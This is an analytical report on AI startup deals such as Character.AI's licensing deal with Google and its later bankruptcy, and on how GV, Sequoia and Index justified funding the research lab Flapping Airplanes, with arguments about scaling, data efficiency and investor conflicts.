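Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's employees, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. The Decoder describes what remained of Inflection as an AI services business. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, more than twice the reported payment, so it could not have repaid its investors in full without using some of its remaining cash. Adept also repaid its investors by combining its remaining cash with the roughly $330 million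 Amazon paid for a license, according to OODA Loop.

Windsurf made software for writing code with AI. OpenAI had been negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion, but the talks collapsed, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff instead. Within days Cognition, the startup that makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, including its product, customers and most of its employees, for an undisclosed price.

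Groq designed chips for running AI models quickly. Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to its technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other leaders. Groq said it would carry on independently under a new chief executive and keep its cloud service open.

Google made two of these deals, paying about $5.1 billion in total. If GV had startups like Character.AI in mind, it was criticizing a practice that Google, a subsidiary of GV's backer Alphabet, had helped establish.

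### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI's decline is the best documented of the four. Two months after the Google deal, the company said it would stop building large language models. Lazzaro reports that Dominic Perella, its interim chief executive, called the competition "insanely expensive" and said that training leading models was hard to finance "on even a very large start-up budget". The company turned to freely available models such as Meta's Llama.

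Character.AI then had many users but little income. By the summer of 2025, its revenue was running at about $30 million a year, mostly from subscriptions at $9.99 a month, and PYMNTS reported that the company was considering a sale. It also faced lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm or kill themselves. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of these suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

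On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US business keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its lawyers told the court that high costs, possible lawsuit liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed to the filing, Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports. The company described its business as unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

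A buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million at an auction that ended in early December, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

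The two bids total about $52 million, or 2 percent of what Google paid in 2024. The investors who sold at $88 a share made large profits, but employees who kept a stake after the Google deal will probably get little or nothing for it, because creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy.

### Did the cost of scale cause the deals?

Character.AI moved away from building its own models largely because of the cost of training them, which is the reason its chief executive gave at the time. Inflection and Adept also set out to train expensive models of their own, and both then lost most of their staff to companies with far more money.

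But a company's ability to pay for training also depends on its revenue. OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round at a $157 billion valuation on the day in October 2024 when news of Character.AI's retreat came out. OpenAI's models cost much more to train than Character.AI's, but investors expected OpenAI to earn the money back. Futurism argues that Character.AI always struggled to bring in revenue. A stronger business could have kept raising money for longer. Character.AI had to build its own models at first to offer convincing conversation, but by 2024 it could download good ones, which was cheaper. Its bankruptcy two years later had more to do with the lawsuits and the cost of running a chatbot for millions of people, most of whom paid nothing, than with the price of pretraining.

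Windsurf and Groq fit GV's explanation less well. Windsurf sold a coding tool and Groq designed chips, so neither depended mainly on training large general models. Together they account for $22.4 billion of the roughly $25.8 billion in the table, or 87 percent. The AI boom made both companies more valuable, and Nvidia wanted Groq's technology because customers were buying so much compute. But demand for AI would have this effect even if nobody believed that scale alone leads to general intelligence.

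The buyers made these deals in large part because they were competing for staff. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, and Google put the people it hired from Character.AI to work on its Gemini models. The $2.7 billion comes to about $84 million for each of the two founders and 30 researchers, although it also paid for a license and bought out every other shareholder.

Merger policy mainly explains the form of the deals. If regulators had been more permissive, Google might have bought and absorbed Character.AI, which instead survived for two years without its founders. A stricter policy might have blocked the hiring arrangements too, but it would not have given Inflection or Adept the money to keep training models. GV blames the belief in scale for this outcome, but the cases show only that building a leading language model was very expensive, which would be just as true if the labs were right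 about scale.

A change of research method would not remove the other causes either. In January 2026, Flapping Airplanes was a small company with sought-after researchers and no revenue, which made it an obvious candidate for a license-and-hire deal.

### Companies that build on other people's models

Cursor is a counterexample to GV's remark if GV meant startups that pay to use the giants' models. It built its coding software largely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November 2025 it announced that its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year, and investors valued it at $29.3 billion. It had begun training its own models by then, but it had grown mostly by making other companies' models more useful to programmers.

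Cursor also came through Ben Spector's incubator, and at its November valuation it would account for more than half of the $50 billion that GV cites in his favor. So the essay's main evidence for Spector's record comes from a company that fits one meaning of "scale orthodoxy," the term the essay uses as a criticism. GV could fairly reply that a company can make money this way without advancing research, but that is different from saying that scale orthodoxy harms startups.

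Companies of this kind do depend on the large labs for the models their customers use. They pay those labs much of their revenue for this access, and the labs can also sell competing products. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with only a few days' notice. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere, and for a time it asked some users to supply their own access to Claude.

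## What GV argued in early 2026

The remark about licensing vehicles is part of one sentence in an essay of about 600 words that cites no studies. GV devotes less than half of the essay to its argument about AI research and about a third to the founders and their staff. This attention to people fits the firm's account of how it works. In GV's profile *Dave Munichiello*, the managing partner who leads its technology investing says that the partners' conversations center on "the highest-potential humans we meet each week" rather than on deals.

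In its investment announcement, GV makes several general claims about how research works, and some are much better supported than others.

### What the labs believe

GV begins by saying that inside the major labs you will see "a marvel of engineering but a stagnation of philosophy", along with a "prevailing dogma" that more power, compute and data bring more intelligence.

Some people at the labs have talked this way. Gary Marcus (2025), an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the approach, recalls in *Fortune* that "scale is all you need" became a motto. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now!" GV could therefore have quoted someone from its own backer's lab. But de Freitas was one researcher, writing more than three years before GV did and before reasoning training. A lab's budget is better evidence of its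 beliefs than a slogan, and OpenAI's spending on experiments suggests it doesn't believe scale is all it needs.

The charge of stagnation is harder to test, because GV does not say what a change of philosophy would look like. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main discoveries behind current language models. Two came after the transformer: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which led to the chatbots of 2022, and the reasoning methods of 2024. Large labs did much of the work on both. If these count as changes of philosophy, the most recent was less than two years old when GV wrote. The charge holds if they count as engineering, but then a lab could hardly refute it without giving up language models.

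The labs may also favor scale because it has kept working. The journal American Affairs describes an AI community in San Francisco with strong norms of reasoning from first principles instead of deferring to consensus, where people take further scaling seriously if the evidence supports it. It also reports sharply different cultures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. These are impressions, and labs with different cultures can still train very similar models. Since a dogma and a well-supported belief look the same while the evidence holds up, it is more useful to look at how the labs respond when the evidence changes. After DeepMind's Chinchilla results, they began using much more data per parameter, a change that people committed to a dogma would not usually make so readily.

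The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a more careful version of GV's complaint in 2024. Gwern argued that once scaling language models had been shown to work, continuing to scale them mostly took money, which very large companies are reasonably good at using. OpenAI could continue for a long time, "becoming more and more successful", before it missed the next important idea for lack of taste. If so, a lab could be in trouble even while doing well by every current measure. This makes the theory hard to test, because no success by a large lab can count against it until someone else has had the important idea first.

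Flapping Airplanes' founders made a similar complaint in a video interview with Munichiello for GV, describing AI as a field short of ideas. This is more useful than complaining of a stagnation of philosophy, because a lab could have open-minded staff and plenty of money and still have no better idea than buying a larger cluster.

The founders have also been more specific than GV about what is wrong with current methods. Asher Spector told TBPN Digest that most reinforcement learning today teaches a model one task at a time, each in isolation, when the aim should be systems that learn across tasks. GV gives no such example. It writes that Flapping Airplanes is "returning to the drawing board" but does not mention possible new loss functions or a possible replacement for gradient descent.

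### The harm to research and startups

GV grants that the current approach "has created tremendous economic value", but blames it for the arms race and the licensing vehicles. This causal explanation holds only if research and startups would have looked different had the labs believed something else. The spending and deals of 2023 to 2025 also had other causes, including competition for staff, and some of those causes would have operated whatever the labs believed.

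GV leaves out the harm to university research, which would best support its argument. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach relays the AI researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the explosion in compute "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress", while industry labs stopped publishing for commercial reasons. University researchers are often the most free to try unfashionable ideas. If Hooker is right, they can no longer test those ideas at a useful scale, and they have trouble finding out what the labs already know.

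There is some evidence that the labs still regularly adopt methods from universities, which weakens this argument. FlashAttention, a faster way of running transformers that the industry adopted widely, came in 2022 from a Stanford team that included Chris Ré, Ben Spector's adviser. But it improved an existing architecture and did not replace it. Flapping Airplanes also may not repair the damage to universities, since it recruits people who might otherwise have started a PhD.

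### Who makes breakthroughs

GV's essay relies heavily on a historical claim, that "the greatest breakthroughs do not come from optimizing the status quo" but from brilliant teams who take risks and "attack the fundamental assumptions of a field". GV gives no example of this, and the claim is close to true by definition, because people tend to reserve the word "breakthrough" for work that overturned an assumption.

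Neural networks are a very good example of an unpopular approach to AI that eventually succeeded. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing in the *London Review of Books*, recalls that they were marginal for decades. Most of the field thought them less promising than symbolic AI, which applied logical rules to knowledge gathered from human experts. Supporters of neural networks persisted despite fierce criticism from colleagues, partly because the networks loosely resembled the brain and could learn from examples. Flapping Airplanes would like to repeat that success. But the history of AI also has counterexamples, such as the chess program that beat Kasparov with more computation and a search method that programmers had used for decades.

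Larger studies give GV some support. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 article in *Nature*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether later work treated a paper as a replacement for what came before it or as an addition to it:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its sources. If 60 later papers cite the paper alone, 20 cite it with its sources and 20 cite only the sources, D is 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper without its sources, and −1 means that they all cite both. Smaller teams tended to score higher, while larger teams tended to develop existing ideas.

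The result is about team size and does not show that brilliant or rebellious teams do better. Work can also displace earlier work without being right or important. The Conversation reports that the effect appears even among teams of one to ten people, so it is relevant to a company that started with 11. It also quotes John Walsh, who studies innovation, suggesting that people in small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. That explanation fits Flapping Airplanes less well, because its seed round came to more than $16 million per employee, and few small teams in the study can have had close to that much at stake.

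Jason Owen-Smith, another researcher quoted on the study, told The Scientist that science needs large teams to strengthen existing ideas as well as small ones to try risky projects. GV's contrast between optimizing and attacking assumptions barely accounts for the work of strengthening existing ideas, though the transformer needed a lot of that work before anyone knew how valuable the architecture was.

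The larger problem is that GV reasons from the winners. Suppose eight of a field's ten great breakthroughs came from teams that rejected its assumptions, and the other two came from conventional teams. If 800 unconventional teams and 50 conventional ones tried, the unconventional teams succeeded 1% of the time and the conventional teams 4%. GV would need to count the failures, which are much harder to find because people mostly forget them. Its claim could be entirely true of past breakthroughs and still be a poor guide to which teams an investor should fund.

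GV then applies the claim to hiring. It writes that the company is recruiting "high-school prodigies, math olympians, and gritty researchers" who "have not yet been indoctrinated into the dogma of scale". GV is partly describing the staff and partly predicting that people who have not learned the standard approach are more likely to find a better one. Newcomers may try things that experienced researchers would dismiss, but they may also spend a year on something that experienced researchers tried and dropped for good reasons. That risk is serious now that the labs publish so little.

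Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever, the critics of 2025, had all spent many years in the field and still doubted scaling, which does not fit GV's argument here. The company also doesn't seem to rely on inexperience as much as GV implies. Smith told TBPN that it hires experienced people as well as new talent, and Index Ventures writes of "pairing world-class researchers with exceptional young talent". GV itself calls Ben Spector "an architect" of the AI ecosystem, so he is not a typical outsider.

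### From data to the next leap

GV's most concrete complaint is that the industry trains models on "more data than a human perceives in a lifetime" and gets results that lack the "fluidity, efficiency, and robustness" of human intelligence. The claim about data is plainly true for text. But people also perceive sights and sounds, and if those are included, the comparison depends on how one measures them.

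The three shortcomings GV describes, in efficiency, robustness and fluidity, need different tests. Efficiency largely repeats the point about data. Robustness would mean giving reliable answers when a problem changes in ways that shouldn't matter, which researchers can measure. Fluidity is so vague that a model could improve for years without people agreeing that it had become fluid. A model that learned an unfamiliar job from about as many examples as a person needs, and then did it as dependably as a person, would count against GV's whole complaint.

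Even if GV is right that current models learn inefficiently, it does not follow that the current approach will fail. An inefficient model can still become as capable as an efficient one if it has enough data. GV would also have to argue that usable data is running out, or that more data will not produce some abilities. Cahn makes the first point when he writes of the internet that "we've run out of it", but GV never does.

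GV predicts that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster" but from "a different approach altogether". It sets no date and does not define a leap. A large improvement from familiar methods and more compute would be clear evidence against the prediction. If the improvement came from a new method run on the world's biggest cluster, both GV and advocates of scaling could claim to have been right.

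Two paragraphs later, GV describes the founders' own belief more mildly, as a need for "new approaches, not just larger clusters". Scaling laws show diminishing returns, so it is reasonable to conclude that larger clusters are not enough. But that does not imply the much stronger claim that the next leap will not come from a larger cluster.

The corrected Chinchilla formula can illustrate the gap. In that formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.157 above the floor. The model's limited size accounts for 0.082 of this and its limited data for 0.075. Suppose a new method made every token as useful as a thousand tokens are now and changed nothing else. The data penalty would fall by a factor of 1,000^0.3658, or about 12.5, to 0.006:

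1.817 + 0.082 + 0.006 ≈ 1.905

The model's limited size would then account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining gap. To lower the loss further, a lab would have to build a larger model, which takes more compute. These numbers are only an illustration, because a truly new method might have a quite different formula, but they show how a company could become a thousand times more data-efficient and still want a bigger cluster. Flapping Airplanes itself will put most of its $180 million toward compute, according to TBPN Digest.

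### A better argument for the same investment

GV could have made a stronger case without accusing anyone of dogma. A field that puts nearly all its money into one method may be exploring too few others, even if that method is the best one known. Cahn comes close to this argument when he writes that a research-first approach should make many bets, each unlikely to work, that "collectively expand the search space".

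Suppose 50 research companies each have a 2 percent chance of finding a much better way to train models, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent, although each company will almost certainly fail. At $180 million apiece they would cost $9 billion, a little over 1 percent of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. The 2 percent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With a chance of 0.1 percent each, the 50 companies together would have only about a 5 percent chance. But the prize could be so valuable that even this might be worth paying for.

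The argument also explains why sensible labs might neglect such bets. A lab that pays for a long shot bears the whole cost if it fails, but rivals can often copy it if it succeeds. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, for example, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Sutskever's point that scaling is the low-risk investment gives labs another reason to avoid long shots. The field as a whole can therefore explore too little even though each lab's choice may be reasonable.

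James Evans, one of the researchers who studied team size, gave similar advice about public research funding. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he recommended acting "like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and funding many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which would fail. The comparison favors GV, but Evans was recommending a large and varied collection of projects, and his advice gives no reason to expect any particular one to succeed. The projects also have to differ from each other. The Decoder describes another startup, Core Automation, that is raising money to research architectures that need far less training data. If a dozen new companies all bet on data efficiency and it turns out to be the wrong target, they will mostly fail together.

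One objection is that outsiders don't know how much the labs already explore. If OpenAI had put 2 percent of its projected 2025 research compute into radically different methods, it would have spent about $180 million, as much as Flapping Airplanes raised in its whole seed round. Another objection comes from a reader discussion at Astral Codex Ten, where one reader took Alexander's post to mean that the labs are content to scale for now but could all turn to intensive research at once if scaling began to run out, and would then find a new paradigm if one existed. On that view, the labs lose little by waiting. GV's claim that a new paradigm takes a world-class team "years of grinding" offers a partial answer, though GV does not use it this way. Labs that began looking only after progress had stalled could lose several years. This reply works only if the labs are doing little of this research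 today, and another reader in the same discussion thought they were already working hard on every available approach.

The case for a wider search also does not establish GV's last prediction, that pure research companies "will birth the next generation of category-defining companies". A small company could find a better method, and a large lab could then copy it or hire the people who found it.

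### Responses to the essay

GV's essay seems to have drawn no substantial published reply. That isn't very surprising, because investors' announcements rarely draw one, and better-known people had already made the essay's main criticism.

Alexander's post comes closest, though it does not mention GV. He is answering people who say that language models can never become AGI, so a new paradigm is necessary and AGI must be too far off to worry about. He thinks the last step fails even if the others are right, because how far off AGI is depends on how much of a new paradigm is needed. He arranges past discoveries like an evolutionary tree, on which a future system might branch off from today's models at a recent point or a very early one.

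GV doesn't claim that AGI is far away, but Alexander's question applies to its "different approach altogether". Flapping Airplanes has talked about both a new loss function and a replacement for gradient descent. A new loss function could leave neural networks, transformers and most of the labs' equipment in place, and the labs could adopt it quickly. A replacement for gradient descent would branch off before modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, and engineers might have to rebuild much of what they have developed since.

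## How Sequoia and Index explained the same investment

David Cahn at Sequoia and the partners at Index Ventures backed Flapping Airplanes at about the same time as GV, but they did not accuse the major labs of dogma. Cahn treats scaling as one of two coherent strategies and worries that too much talent is going into it. Index's partners wrote mostly about the founders.

### Cahn's two paradigms

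Cahn describes the debate in AI as a choice between a scaling paradigm and a research paradigm. Under the scaling paradigm, society puts "as much as the economy can muster" into larger versions of today's language models, in the hope that this leads to AGI. Under the research paradigm, AGI is two or three breakthroughs away, so more resources should go to long-running research, especially projects that may take 5 to 10 years.

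Compute-first and research-first companies differ most in how long they are willing to wait for results. A compute-first company would build the biggest cluster it could and favor work that produces results within one or two years, while a research-first company would divide its resources between short-term and long-term work.

Cahn concedes that the divide is "far from absolute". A research breakthrough lets a lab get more out of its chips, and researchers need chips to make breakthroughs. This concession makes his account more accurate than GV's, given how much OpenAI spends on experiments, but it also makes real labs harder to classify. If a lab spent billions of dollars a year on experiments, nearly all meant to produce results within 18 months, its budget would suggest it was research-first, but its deadlines would suggest it was compute-first. Outsiders can estimate the budgets, but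 they rarely know how long a lab's projects run.

He does not name the two or three breakthroughs. If data efficiency is one of them, Flapping Airplanes could succeed completely and AGI would still need one or two more. The number of breakthroughs also doesn't determine when AGI would arrive, because three that each took five years would take fifteen years in sequence but only five if separate teams worked on them at the same time. *AI in 2026*, Cahn's forecast from December 2025, put AGI in the 2030s "at earliest", which is compatible with both timelines.

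Cahn sees data, not compute, as the bottleneck, though other researchers disagree. Seven months earlier, in Sequoia's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (June 2025), he had called talent the new bottleneck, because compute was becoming more abundant and labs were offering star researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Both views could be right, since a lab that is short of data may need unusual people to find a way around the shortage.

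The June essay fits less well with what GV and Cahn wrote in January. Cahn said in June that large clusters alone were not enough and that "everyone" understood the need for new breakthroughs. If so, scale orthodoxy was not the prevailing belief at the labs, and recognizing that scale isn't enough did not make Flapping Airplanes "countercultural", as Cahn now calls it. In December he described the later dates for AGI as "the new consensus". His best defense is that lab leaders can agree that they need breakthroughs and still run their companies in a way that makes breakthroughs unlikely.

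### The drain on PhD programs

Cahn mainly worries that the race to scale could delay AGI. Large companies hire people who would otherwise do PhDs and put many of them to work on scaling, which leaves fewer people for fundamental research. He supports this by quoting a post in which he wrote that corporate politics tends to favor "in vogue, consensus ideas" over radical ones that may take years to prove.

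Cahn's *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the post he quotes, is mainly about money. It is undated, but he discusses GPT-5 in it and his list of posts as of 23 August 2025 does not include it, so he probably wrote it late that year. Companies were then talking about data centers that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts, and he thought only AGI could justify such an investment. Yet he saw GPT-5 as an incremental improvement, and prominent researchers were predicting later dates for AGI than they had before. He argued that the probability of AGI implied by the spending was diverging from the probability implied by scientists' reasoning.

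He then gave three reasons why the rush to scale might make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. The labs' pay offers made it almost impossible for students to stay in a PhD program, incentives inside the labs encouraged people to think only one to three years ahead, and corporate politics worked against unpopular ideas. He concluded that concentrating on one approach would prove a mistake "if AGI turns out to be a science problem rather than an engineering problem".

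In January, Cahn kept his argument about talent but dropped most of his argument about money, which has since weakened. He had put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $5 billion, and by May 2026 it had passed $47 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). In July, Cahn noted that coding AI had made the path to revenue clearer, according to Buteau's summary of his writings, but he also raised his estimate of the lifetime revenue needed to justify one year of spending to $1.5 trillion.

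There is good evidence that talent is leaving universities. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to leave for a company within a year as researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. The two groups differ in both seniority and citations, so the comparison doesn't show how much either one matters. It also covers people who already have research careers, while Cahn is mainly concerned with students who leave a PhD or never start one. A talented person's move to a company delays AGI only if that person would have made more progress at a university, with far less compute.

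As a remedy, Cahn proposes a company that offers something like a PhD, with independence and long time horizons, but with better pay. This is consistent, because he objects more to the kind of work people do at the large labs than to their leaving academia. He doesn't say whether the company would publish its methods, as university researchers normally do.

### Profit, AGI and a "young person's AGI lab"

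Cahn sees profit and AGI as the two sensible motives for starting an AI company. He recommends the profit motive to founders who build applications, because people use AI for far less than it can already do. He calls Flapping Airplanes a "pure play" on AGI, meaning that its investors are betting on AGI and little else.

This puts Cahn at odds with GV over companies that build on other firms' models. GV appeals to researchers tired of "merely fine-tuning the giants", while Cahn predicts a "golden age for builders". Sequoia backs many such builders. Its *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that the partner Pat Grady advised founders at the firm's April 2026 conference on how to protect businesses built on the labs' models.

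The "young person's AGI lab" is Cahn's name for the company's approach to hiring. He says it rests on the beliefs that young people have always unlocked fundamental science and that anyone smart and ambitious can learn to do AI research. His example is Albert Einstein, who published his most famous papers in 1905, at 26. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* supports a more limited version of the claim. Outsiders, including people early in their careers, are more willing to replace existing theories because they are less attached to them. Insiders are often better at working theories out in detail, and science needs both. "Always" is too strong because the team behind AlexNet in 2012 included Geoffrey Hinton, who was 64, along with two graduate students.

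Cahn was speaking for himself more than for his firm. On 14 January, two weeks before the funding announcement, his colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang published an essay called "2026: This is AGI", which Climateer Investing's *Sequoia Capital* (2026) reprints in part. "AGI is here, now," they wrote, and they described agents that can work through long tasks as "functionally AGI". They were judging AI by the work it can do, and Cahn may have a more demanding definition. Still, it is hard to read Sequoia's investment as the firm's verdict against current methods, because two of its senior people had just announced that those methods had worked.

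### Index's post

Shardul Shah and Mark Xu of Index Ventures devote one of their nine paragraphs to the company's research and most of the others to people. Xu had known Asher Spector since they were students at Harvard. Shah met Ben Spector by chance in Chris Ré's office at Stanford, took a two-hour walk with him, then phoned Xu and called Ben "a sensation". When Asher later mentioned that the brothers were thinking of starting a company, Xu texted Shah that he could physically feel his excitement.

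Shah and Xu are cautious in their technical paragraph. They write that today's models "could be orders of magnitude more data-efficient" and that there "may be" entirely new ways of learning still to discover. They point out that people learn to speak and reason from very little language, and they want the founders to be free to explore without committing to one technical path at the start. They don't mention clusters or compute, and they mention the leading labs only to say that researchers there seek Ben's advice.

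The table compares the reasons the three firms gave.

| | GV | Sequoia (Cahn) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with current practice | Belief in scale has become dogma and made research an arms race | Too much talent goes to short-term scaling work | Models learn from far more data than people need; no criticism of the labs |
| The bottleneck | A lack of different approaches | Data, not compute | Methods of learning |
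| Why this team | Ben Spector attracts talent; the staff have not absorbed the dogma | The brothers spot raw talent; the staff are young and able | The partners have known the brothers for years; their skills complement each other |
| Time horizon | "Years of grinding" | 5 to 10 years | "Long-term", with no figure |

GV and Cahn also explain the arms race differently. In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, which Sequoia published in 2024, Cahn wrote that optimism about AI was only one cause of the spending. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were also defending a cloud computing market worth $250 billion a year, and none could risk waiting while the others built.

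The firms agree most about the founders. Cahn opens by writing that he sometimes meets a founder so good that he would back them whatever they worked on, and Shah and Xu open almost the same way. If they mean it, they might have invested in the Spectors even if the brothers had planned to build a larger ordinary language model.

### Who led the seed round

GV writes that it co-led the "initial funding rounds" with Sequoia, and that Index and Menlo Ventures participated. Shah and Xu write that Index co-led the investment with GV and Sequoia. Cahn doesn't mention who led. The GV and Index accounts therefore differ on whether Index was a co-lead.

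The firms may be describing different transactions. Sequoia became the company's partner in 2025, and GV's use of the plural suggests more than one sale of shares. GV and Sequoia could have led an early sale, and Index could have helped set the terms of a later one. GV may also have described its partners' roles loosely. Index's role affects how much weight the round deserves as evidence, because three firms judged the price independently if Index was a lead, and perhaps only two did otherwise.

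The Decoder named GV, Sequoia and Index as the source of the $180 million but didn't distinguish their roles or mention Menlo. It grouped Flapping Airplanes with Core Automation as companies trying to replace the way AI learns. That description is closer to Cahn's and Index's accounts than to GV's complaint about the culture of the labs.

### What the investors already owned

GV ends its case by arguing that firms that backed the incumbent labs are also backing Flapping Airplanes. It writes that this "tells you everything you need to know", namely that AI still has huge wins left and plenty of room for new entrants.

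The factual part is largely true. eWeek's *Sequoia Joins AI Investment in Anthropic* reported in January 2026 that Sequoia had major stakes in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI and was about to invest in Anthropic. Sequoia took part in the $30 billion round that Anthropic completed on 12 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). In May it was one of four lead investors in Anthropic's next round, which raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion.

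Menlo has backed Anthropic heavily. In 2024 it raised a $750 million fund from many small investors to buy Anthropic shares, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic* lists Menlo among the investors in the February round.

Index is a weaker example. The best-known lab it has backed is Mistral, a French developer of language models. Andre writes in *Mistral* that Index made a seed investment and later put in more. Index Ventures' *Backing Mistral, From First Check to Europe's Next Powerhouse* dates the relationship to when the founders had barely incorporated. Mistral is established, but it is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic did not name Index among the main investors in its May round.

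GV is itself connected to the labs through Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind outright. Alphabet also held an estimated 14 percent of Anthropic before it committed another $40 billion in April, according to Fortune (2026), and about 6 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alphabet recorded a $99 billion gain on its shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026, most of it from Anthropic and SpaceX. The whole $180 million seed round equals less than 0.2 percent of that gain.

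These holdings create conflicts of interest. Venture firms used to back one company in each new field, partly because an investor who sits on a company's board learns its plans. Sam Altman said under oath in 2025 that OpenAI had not broadly barred its investors from backing rivals. But investors with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors, according to The American Bazaar. Cahn says he has met every person Flapping Airplanes has hired, which makes his role hard to call passive, so the rule could apply if OpenAI counted the company as a competitor.

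Flapping Airplanes has more to lose from such conflicts. To raise money, it has to tell investors something about its research, and some of those investors own shares in labs that could use a successful method on a much larger scale. If a large lab copied the method, an investor with shares in both companies might still do well, but the founders would not.

### How much the investment shows

Investors in the large labs often back other companies too, which weakens GV's argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing PitchBook data, reports that at least 95 of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors also hold shares in Anthropic, though some bought from existing shareholders rather than from the companies. As early as April 2025, TBPN Digest's *Sequoia, Lightspeed, and Dragoneer hold stakes in four or more competing foundation* (2025) described firms that had stopped trying to pick a single winner among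 the labs. The article left open whether they thought the labs' models were becoming interchangeable or couldn't tell which lab would win.

A fund like this might buy shares in Flapping Airplanes as a hedge, an investment that should gain value if its others lose. Suppose the four named investors split the $180 million equally, so that each paid $45 million for 3 percent of the company. Suppose also that one of them holds $2 billion of shares in large labs. If a data-efficient method made the labs' models obsolete, those shares might lose half their value, or $1 billion. If Flapping Airplanes had found the method and was then worth $150 billion, the 3 percent would be worth $4.5 billion, ignoring the dilution from later share sales:

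break-even probability = $45 million / $4.5 billion = 1 percent

The fund could therefore think the company 99 percent likely to fail and still consider the price fair. To expect to triple its money on average, it would need to put the chance of success at only 3 percent. It would not have to agree with GV that the labs are dogmatic, or with Cahn that data is the bottleneck.

The cost would also be modest for a large firm. Prakash (2024) reports in *The European VC wunderkind behind Mistral, Revolut and Slack* that Index had just raised $2.3 billion for new funds, and $45 million would be about 2 percent of that.

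Hedging may be too simple an explanation, because venture funds mostly look for enormous successes and their limited partners can spread their own risks. Fear of missing out would lead funds to make the same investment. Karan Mehandru, an investor at Madrona Venture Group, told the *New York Times* that few large funds want to say they "missed both" OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 20 venture firms turned Anthropic down early on, according to one of its investors, so funds have a recent example of how cautious investors can miss very large returns.

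Still, the investment is some evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong and so have more reason than most commentators to check a claim before acting on it. Martin Casado of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz told Newcomer that early funding rounds are part of an efficient market, in which startups that later succeed tend to have raised money at higher prices than those that fail. By that standard, $1.5 billion for a company with 11 employees is a strong signal. But Casado was still going through his firm's data to see whether it supported him, and an investor writing in Fortune (2011) had reported nearly the opposite. At several firms, the investor had found that partners were often wrong when they agreed on a deal, and blamed groupthink.

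GV can't easily use the investors' agreement as proof, because it begins its essay by warning that consensus is "rarely where the future is built." It still ends the essay by citing the support of some of the best-known firms in Silicon Valley.

The investors also had no finished method to judge. Cahn expects the company to make bets "in a variety of directions", and Index praises its freedom from any single path. Their investments support the claim that these founders might find something valuable, which fits GV's modest conclusion that there is room for new entrants, but they give little support to the claim that the labs have stopped thinking. Four months after joining the $180 million round, Sequoia took a leading role in a $65 billion round for Anthropic, which would be much stronger evidence in the labs' favor if such investments counted as evidence about them.

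Cahn's conduct is better evidence of conviction than the size of the check. In June 2025, before Flapping Airplanes existed, he argued that large clusters were not enough, so he did not invent the view to promote the investment. He also says he has met nearly every candidate the company interviewed, and a partner at a large venture firm has little time to spare.

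## Do models need far more data than people? The debate of 2026

GV, Cahn and Index all rely on the claim that people learn from far less data than AI models do. The open questions are what that gap measures and how much of it a better learning method could close.

### Where the founders' estimate comes from

The founders' estimate, that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, is easy to reproduce. Suppose a child hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, until the age of 18:

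2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

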